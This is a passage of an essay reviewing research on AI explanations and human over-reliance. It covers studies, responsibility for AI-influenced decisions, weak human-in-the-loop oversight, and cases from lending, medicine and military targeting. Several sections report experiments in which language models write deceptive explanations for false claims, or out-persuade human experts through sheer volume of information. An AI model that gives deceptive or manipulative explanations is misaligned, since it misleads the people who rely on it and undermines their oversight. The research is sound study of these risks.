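| Errors become easier to see | 10 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 84 |

In the second row, her score rises although she catches fewer errors, because she defers more often to a model that is usually right. The bank would still do better without her review. Her review helps only in the third row.

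*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explained advice, but the researchers tested only correct advice. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will look helpful. Experiments therefore need to include wrong advice and report the responses to it separately.

### Doctors, biased advice and heat maps

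In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect people from bad AI advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three illnesses was to be the cause. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half also saw images explaining the predictions.

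| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations seemed to recover about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased advice. That difference could easily be luck, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. This range also means the experiment doesn't prove that the explanations were useless. But people who saw the explanations still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI.

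In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of an X-ray can't tell what the model inferred from it.

Specialists don't seem to gain much from heat maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and practice may explain some of it because the heat map always came last. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated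 counterfactual images above two other kinds of explanation for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these ratings don't show whether the images improved their decisions.

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that the maps sometimes improved performance but often made no difference and sometimes did harm. Benefits were less common when the task was about the image, as a doctor's is, than when it was about the AI.

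### The average effect is close to zero

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people chose between two answers. The measure was

standardised difference = (average accuracy in one group − average accuracy in the other) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how much accuracy varies from person to person. People with explained AI advice beat people with no help by 0.52, but that figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. Compared with people who got the advice alone, they were ahead by only 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add less than one point.

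Even this advantage may be overstated. In the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, it was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The advantage was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these estimates were too uncertain to rank.

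Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. If they lead people to accept more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, the gains and losses partly cancel out. Haag's measure, the share of correct decisions, can't show this.

In the largest recent review, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 107 experimental papers. In most of the experiments that measured acceptance, explanations made people more willing to follow AI advice. Only a small portion measured how well people then did the task, and their results conflict. Performance improved in some, but in others it stayed the same or declined, which the experimenters attributed to information overload or to people looking for confirmation of what they already believed.

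Few of these experiments measured whether people noticed errors. Some that did found that explanations improved overall performance but made people worse at noticing errors, as in the second row of the table of invented scores. Jabbour's result therefore looks fairly typical: explanations made correct advice more useful but gave little protection against wrong advice. But most of the experiments ran online, and many used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, so they are better evidence about casual users than about professionals deciding about a patient or a borrower.

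### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Most of this research predates language models, which give their reasons in prose. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of reasons, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. The researchers had prepared these texts using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. This is how often the participants then gave the correct answer:

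| | Answer only | Reasons | Sources | Reasons and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Reasons made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, as most experiments in the review by Reinhard and colleagues also found. Sources helped in both cases. When Theta was wrong, reasons also made people more confident in their answers and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent. A loan officer who gets a memo with reasons may likewise feel less need to open the file.

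Which format is best depends on how often the system is right. If that share is q, then

expected score = q × (score when it is right) + (1 − q) × (score when it is wrong)

On these figures, giving reasons alone beats giving sources alone only if the system is right more than about 75 percent of the time. Giving both beats giving sources alone if the system is right more than about 57 percent of the time. For a system that is right 80 percent of the time, like the loan officer's model, the formula gives scores of 58 percent for the answer only, 65 for sources, 66 for reasons and 69 for both. Someone who accepted every answer would score 80. Under-reliance would then cause more errors than over-reliance, and reasons would help mainly by persuading people to accept the system's answers more often.

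This calculation assumes that people would treat a better system the same way, which is doubtful. The participants never learned how accurate Theta was, and the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. An officer who had worked with a good model for a year would probably accept more of its advice, including more of its mistakes.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83 percent of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so differences between the questions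 may explain part of the gap.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37 percent of the time, against 24 percent for those who had sources and ignored them, though this may be because more careful people click more. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which Kim and colleagues warn is not always true of the links that language models provide. Links to unreliable sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

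### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written to support a falsehood, whereas Theta's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half saw only a label, "true" or "false". The others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback was wrong.

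According to one false headline, for instance, Planned Parenthood was planning an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described this as true and gave details of a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong label on belief | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The wrong label caused most of the harm, and the explanation added a little under half as much. So if a bank hid a memo's reasons, a bad recommendation would still influence its decisions.

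Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content made the false reasons more persuasive. A simpler cause may be that people who already lean towards the right answer have more room to change their ratings when a deceptive explanation contradicts that answer than when an honest one confirms it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the figures in the table.

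People resisted logically invalid explanations to some extent, meaning explanations that could be true without making the conclusion true. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the average increase in belief from adding an explanation. For true headlines, the effect of invalid reasoning was not statistically significant. A loan officer might therefore notice that a memo's facts don't support refusal, but she would need other evidence to discover that the facts are wrong.

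People who did well on a test of careful thinking, which required resisting the first answer that comes to mind, were swayed about as much as others. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Self-rated knowledge measures confidence rather than expertise, so this result doesn't show that experienced loan officers would be easier to fool.

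An earlier version of the research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested trivia, and one of its examples is wrong. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, supported by an explanation about matte black paint. It treats the correct explanation, that manufacturers paint the box bright orange to make it visible after a crash, as deceptive. The researchers had checked the explanations themselves, yet they accepted a specific but false one. The mistake doesn't affect the results for headlines.

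### Persuasion by quantity

Newer models argue much better than GPT-3. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Over four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 written conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

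The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that support this explanation, in which the amount of factual content in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the reader. But findings on tailoring conflict, and one team found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

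A credit memo differs from those debates because it recommends a decision that the officer can check against a file. But a language model can list twenty facts about an applicant in seconds, and if each takes a minute to check, the officer will probably check a few and let the rest persuade her. If the number of facts persuades people, a bank could limit the memo to the three or four that matter most and require a source for each. That would also make a weak case for refusal easier to spot.

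Developers often train commercial language models on people's ratings of their answers, and Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. This training may therefore favor such explanations, which could make wrong answers more convincing.

### When explanations do expose errors

An explanation can help someone catch errors only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and noticing the difference takes less effort than working out the answer alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. Danry and colleagues cite that result alongside other studies in which honest explanations helped people judge information or make better decisions. Theta's contradictions were also easy to check, because readers needed only the paragraph in front of them.

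The memo on the refused applicant partly passes this test. If it links her debt figure to last year's credit report, the officer can see the date and ask for a new report, but if it only describes her debts as heavy, the officer can't tell that the figure is out of date. If the figure is right but the model gives debts too much weight, the link won't show the error, because the officer has nothing to compare the weight with.

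Readers also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Reinhard and colleagues cite Wang and Yin, who argue that people need to know the subject to understand an explanation at all. In Lee and Chew's experiment, also from the review, counterfactual explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice among both experts and laypeople, although laypeople were more prone to over-reliance. Haag's average for counterfactuals was about zero. Both findings could be true if counterfactuals suit some tasks better than others, or if they also lead people to reject more correct advice.

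Research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also covered in the same review, found that too much information about a model kept people from spotting its errors, even when they could predict how it would behave. This is a difficulty for Rudin's view, because people can follow a model and still miss its mistakes. Overload is unlikely with the points card for the refused loan, which has only two rules, but it might occur with a scorecard of thirty.

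### Deciding first, showing doubt and hearing both sides

Designers have proposed several ways to make people think for themselves when they get advice, such as having them decide before they see it or restricting their access to it. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices that compared three such designs. The designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but participants found them more demanding, which could put people off using the system.

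People who decide first can still be misled. Everyone in the headline experiment gave a rating before seeing the AI's feedback, and deceptive explanations still swayed them. Deciding first may also make people too resistant to advice. If the loan officer grew attached to her first opinion, she might overrule 9 of the model's errors but 16 of its correct answers, and her score would fall to 73. A bank that tries this should record her decision before and after she sees the advice. Where it later learns whether the borrower repaid, it can count how often the advice improved or worsened her decision.

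Showing a model's uncertainty helps people choose which cases to decide themselves. Suppose a model assesses 100 applications and gets 20 wrong. It flags 30 as doubtful, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. An officer accepts the model's answers on the other 70, of which 65 are right. She decides the 30 herself and gets 70 percent of them right, which adds 21 correct decisions, for a total of 86. If the model had flagged 30 applications at random, they would contain about 6 errors. She would then accept about 56 correct answers and add the same 21, for a total of about 77. Showing uncertainty is useful only if the model is wrong more often on the cases it flags.

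The research on language models supports this only partly. Kim and colleagues report that several teams have highlighted uncertain parts of a model's answer or added phrases that express doubt, and that only some of these methods help people rely on the model appropriately. Reinhard and colleagues note that confidence scores can help people adjust their trust but don't explain the model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which inconsistencies between a model's responses reduced over-reliance. If 20 runs on the same file split 12 to 8, seeing that split might make the officer look more closely than a single confident memo would. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a unanimous result could then falsely reassure her.

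There is less evidence for giving reasons on both sides, which Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed but did not test. An officer with one memo for approval and another for refusal can't simply agree with the machine, and each memo may mention facts that the other leaves out. But a model that argues well for false claims could make the weaker side look as strong as the other. Reinhard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which people who were already very unsure made worse decisions after seeing alternatives to the AI's suggestion.

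The memo could also replace some of its reasons with questions. In earlier research that Danry and colleagues cite, people were better at judging whether an argument was logical when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated the reason. For the refused loan, the memo could include the question of whether the debt figure of 11,000 counts anything she has already repaid. The officer would have to open the file to answer. The officer will catch the error this way only if the model generates that question or the memo's designer included it.

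## Who is responsible when people follow an AI recommendation

A loan officer refuses an applicant because an AI-generated memo lists her debts as 11,000, although she has already repaid 7,000 of that. The officer trusted the memo, the bank bought the software, the vendor built it on another company's language model, and a credit agency supplied the old figure. An accurate explanation would show all of them what went wrong, but they could still disagree about who is responsible.

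### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible when a person follows an AI recommendation. The idea dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines undermine the usual practice of holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, even in principle, so neither can fairly be held responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

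Critics reply that people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing its details. A bank that knows its model gets 20 in 100 applications wrong can't say which 20, but it still chose to use the model. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is any responsibility gap, partly because blame is only one of the ways people hold one another responsible. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why such a gap, if it exists, would be a problem. John Danaher argued the same year that some gaps may be welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices.

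Much of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. The refused applicant might want several things, and different people could provide them.

| What she might want | Who could provide it |
|---|---|
| Someone to blame | Possibly nobody, if everyone took reasonable care |
| Someone to defend the decision to her | The loan officer, if she had reasons of her own |
| An account to a regulator or court | The bank's senior managers |
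| Someone to stop the error happening again | The bank, the vendor and the credit agency |
| Compensation | The bank, even if it was not at fault, where the law provides for this |

Matthias's argument threatens the first row most. A bank can pay compensation and correct its records without anyone settling who deserves blame.

The other rows can fail for practical reasons. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. If the vendor has since updated the model, the bank may not be able to tell which version produced the applicant's refusal. The bank could have prevented this by keeping better records.

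### Blaming the nearest human

When an automated system fails, people may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human closest to the system takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers.

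One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean the valve was shut, and much of the blame then fell on them.

The loan officer is in a similar position. If the memo gives its reasons and she signs it, the bank has a document showing that she had the information and approved the refusal. To have any control over the decision, she also needs things the memo can't provide: the original records, enough time to compare them with the memo, permission to disagree without being penalised, and another option for handling the application. Without these, a better explanation can make her position worse, because others can more easily say that she should have noticed the mistake.

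A case study in a June 2026 report by the FSB, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, shows how much checking this could take. A medium-sized bank built an assistant that reads the financial documents of small firms and drafts credit proposals. It cut the time needed for a first draft from more than a day to 15 minutes, and extracted data with over 80 percent accuracy. Suppose that each figure has an 80 percent chance of being right and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten figures in a proposal are right is then

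0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so nearly nine proposals in ten would contain a mistake. The real figure could be much better, since the report does not say how the bank measured accuracy. But an approver who answers for the figures may have to spend much of the saved time checking them.

### Consent to a treatment nobody can explain

A patient's consent moves some responsibility from the doctor to the patient, who accepts certain risks. If an AI system recommends chemotherapy and the doctor can't explain why it recommended that over surgery for this patient, it isn't obvious that the patient can give informed consent.

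Patients can usually give valid consent to a treatment without knowing how it works. They validly consented to lithium when no doctor could explain its effect on mood. They needed to know what illness they had, what the treatment involved, its likely benefits and risks, and the alternatives. A doctor can explain all of that when an AI system recommends chemotherapy, and can add how often the system's recommendations have been right.

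A recommendation contains a judgment about what matters. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this point in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived. Some patients would rather have fewer months with less pain. If the doctor doesn't know the basis for the ranking, neither the doctor nor the patient will realise that someone else has made this choice for the patient.

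Knowing what the developers designed the system to achieve is enough to fix this, but it would not show the doctor that the system had misread the patient's kidney results, which is the sort of mistake patients rely on doctors to catch. Consent therefore seems defensible if the doctor discloses that the recommendation came from a system and has independent grounds for thinking the treatment suits this patient. A doctor with no such grounds is only passing the recommendation on, and should tell the patient so.

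### Losing the skill to disagree

People can catch a system's mistakes only if they can still do the work themselves. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. The software marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

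| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

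It may not have been a loss of skill either. Nobody assigned patients at random to be examined with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also became much busier, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months before, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it can't establish that AI made the doctors worse.

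AI assistance may also affect how people learn new skills. In an experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so this is only a hint that explanations protect learning.

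For a bank, the risk would build up slowly. An officer who has judged thousands of files herself can notice when a memo gives too much weight to a short employment record, but her successor may have read only memos. Elish discusses a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so.

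### The same mistake at every bank

When loan officers make mistakes, the applicant can go to another bank. If each of five banks wrongly refuses 10 percent of good borrowers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same good borrower is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model on the same data, it is one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so no bank would find the problem by testing its own accuracy. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because human officers share prejudices and banks often buy the same credit reports.

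Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the ethics of arbitrary decisions change when many employers use the same system. One employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason does them little harm, but a system that applies that reason everywhere can shut them out of a whole line of work. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. If two firms use the same ranking, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the list and loses the benefit of an independent opinion.

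Good explanations would not help the applicant much. She would get five letters giving the same reason and might mistake them for five independent judgments that she was a bad risk. Responsibility is also hard to assign, since each bank caused only one refusal. The FSB lists dependence on a few outside providers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. A regulator that tracked which lenders share a model could help address both these risks and the harm to applicants.

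### Decisions that should perhaps stay with people

Some people think a machine should not decide whom to punish or kill, however accurate it is and however well it explains itself. The best argument for this view applies even to a machine that makes no errors. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that killing in war has to be done for the right reasons, and that machines can't act for reasons at all. On this view, even a faithful and legally sound explanation of why a man was a legitimate target would not be enough if a weapon made the decision, because nobody would have judged that he should die.

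The argument is even stronger for punishment. According to the philosopher Antony Duff, a community uses punishment to condemn what offenders did and to call on them to respond. A machine could impose the same prison term, but condemnation has to come from someone who holds the offender to account and could have been persuaded to show mercy. Even if the machine generates a statement of reasons with the right words, no one has condemned the crime.

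The usual reply is that victims care more about the results than about the attacker's reasons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger. If a machine would kill five civilians by mistake where soldiers would kill ten, leaving the decision to soldiers means five more civilians die. Soldiers also often act from bad motives, but few people think this alone makes an otherwise lawful attack wrong. And the commanders who deploy a weapon do have reasons, which others can examine.

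This reply works better for killing than for punishment. Stopping an enemy attack achieves its purpose whatever anyone was thinking, but condemnation achieves its purpose only if a person is doing the condemning. The reply also depends on machines doing less harm, which the record so far doesn't support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into the American military's early use of AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI targeting, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The rise doesn't show that AI was the cause, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year it launched the AI programme.

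Both sides agree more than they seem to. Someone who wants a human to make decisions about killing can't be satisfied with an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen, because that officer hasn't judged anything either.

### What human oversight requires

Most laws and company policies address these worries by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the system's output before it takes effect. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop the system, and stay alert to their own tendency to defer to it. The organisation must give them the training, authority and support to do so. For credit models, these duties now start in December 2027.

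Reviewers often approve nearly everything, partly through carelessness, but also because a reviewer who has seen 30 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. Overruling the system also takes more work than clicking to agree, and it needs a justification. Reviewers have a further incentive to agree because they can blame the model if they follow a bad recommendation, whereas wrongly overruling it is their own mistake.

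Reviewers also miss errors when they have the right information. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the aircraft's size, but fired anyway. Crootof blames this mainly on deference to the machine. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recalls that investigators at the time blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Both explanations fit the facts, but only Crootof's gives a reason to redesign the display.

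In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and shift the blame to front-line staff. Elish made a similar complaint, but here the policies themselves create the crumple zone.

Financial regulators have begun to say similar things. In February 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that people in the industry had warned the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives of the Bank of England and the FSB themselves questioned the human-in-the-loop model in May, and suggested that firms keeping overall accountability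 matters more. The FSB's June report gives a reason, listing the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among several misconceptions that weaken oversight, along with the belief that AI is nearly always right.

Human review still has a role in overseeing AI. The law firm Freshfields notes that the FSB describes six forms of oversight, ranging from people approving every decision to people handling only exceptions, and asks firms to match the form to the risk. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a workshop group listed a human in the loop among the features that support explainability, along with adversarial testing and auditable records.

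To be accountable for the whole process, the bank would have to test the officer's review as it would any other component. The bank could slip memos with known mistakes into her ordinary work. If she caught 5 of 20, her signature would be little assurance that a memo was correct, and the bank would have to give her fewer files, better records or a different job. The managers who set her workload would then have to answer for the result. A firm could also misuse the idea by dropping human review to save money and claiming that it still had "overall accountability".

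### State v. Loomis

In 2013, Wisconsin authorities accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the score at sentencing and gave him six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he couldn't examine how the program had produced the score. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry warnings for judges, including that the method is secret, that it relies on data about groups, and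 that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders' risk too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The court accepted the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and did not decide whether the score was accurate. That leaves the judge fully responsible, as people who want humans to decide punishment would ask. But the warnings leave the judge in the same position as the loan officer with an unverifiable memo. The judge learns from them that the score might be too high, but not by how much or whether this applies to the defendant. A judge can also write the same independent reasons whether or not the score influenced the sentence, so nobody can tell from the judgment whether the limits worked.

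### The nH Predict lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is a proposed class action over the use of nH Predict, which the complaint describes as an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Payerchin, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported in November 2023 that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The complaint alleges that the insurer used the algorithm to override doctors and end elderly patients' coverage too early, and that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. It also alleges that Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, lost his coverage after 19 days of physical therapy, and that his family then paid between 12,000 and 14,000 dollars a month.

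UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the company has since had to hand over internal information. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

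The best-known claim in the complaint is that the algorithm is wrong 90 percent of the time. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The people who appealed probably had the strongest cases, so the true error rate could be far lower. It could also be high, but it is unknown because the other 99,800 denials were not appealed.

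If the allegation about discipline is true, the employees had no real control. Even with a perfect explanation of each prediction, they could have seen when it was wrong but not acted on it. If the company is right, there should be a record of medical staff regularly departing from the predictions, and the internal documents may show whether they did.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. President Trump told reporters in March he believed Iran had done it. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

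What is known about the causes comes mainly from unnamed officials. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased review. They described these failures:

- American databases still listed the site as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017.
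- An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
- Some staff relied too much on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and recommending targets, and expected it to flag outdated records.
- The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm each one.
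- The regional command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site beforehand.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. That suggests such a check was possible before February, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it.

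In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the article noted that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not buildings it has already listed. This earlier reporting seemed to clear the software entirely, but it doesn't really contradict the later account, since relying too much on software is also a human mistake.

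An explanation might not have saved the school. It could have accurately shown that Maven recommended the site because the database listed it as a military base, which would have been a good reason to strike if the record had been right. The explanation would have helped only if it had included the record's date and an officer had had time to check the record against recent images. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts now want software to make such checks automatically and pass anomalies to people.

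In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". This is the most formal finding so far, but "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's, and the mission blamed the state rather than any officer or company.

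Crootof argued in April, before most of these details were public, that it would be a mistake to blame AI or to trust a human in the loop to prevent the next strike. She blames the way the Pentagon chooses targets and the leaders who had scrapped its programme for reducing civilian harm. The reported staff cuts support her argument. They also make it unlikely that the people who approved the target on the day deserve most of the blame, though those people could still have asked how old the record was.

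Crootof describes a gap in the law that would exist even without AI. If nobody acts wilfully, nobody is criminally liable for a death in war, and if the state broke no international rule, it owes nothing either. The law protects contractors from claims over defective products. Even a conviction would not guarantee the victims' families any money. She therefore wants a system that compensates civilians for wartime accidents, so that families like those in Minab could get some redress without first proving which person or program was at fault.
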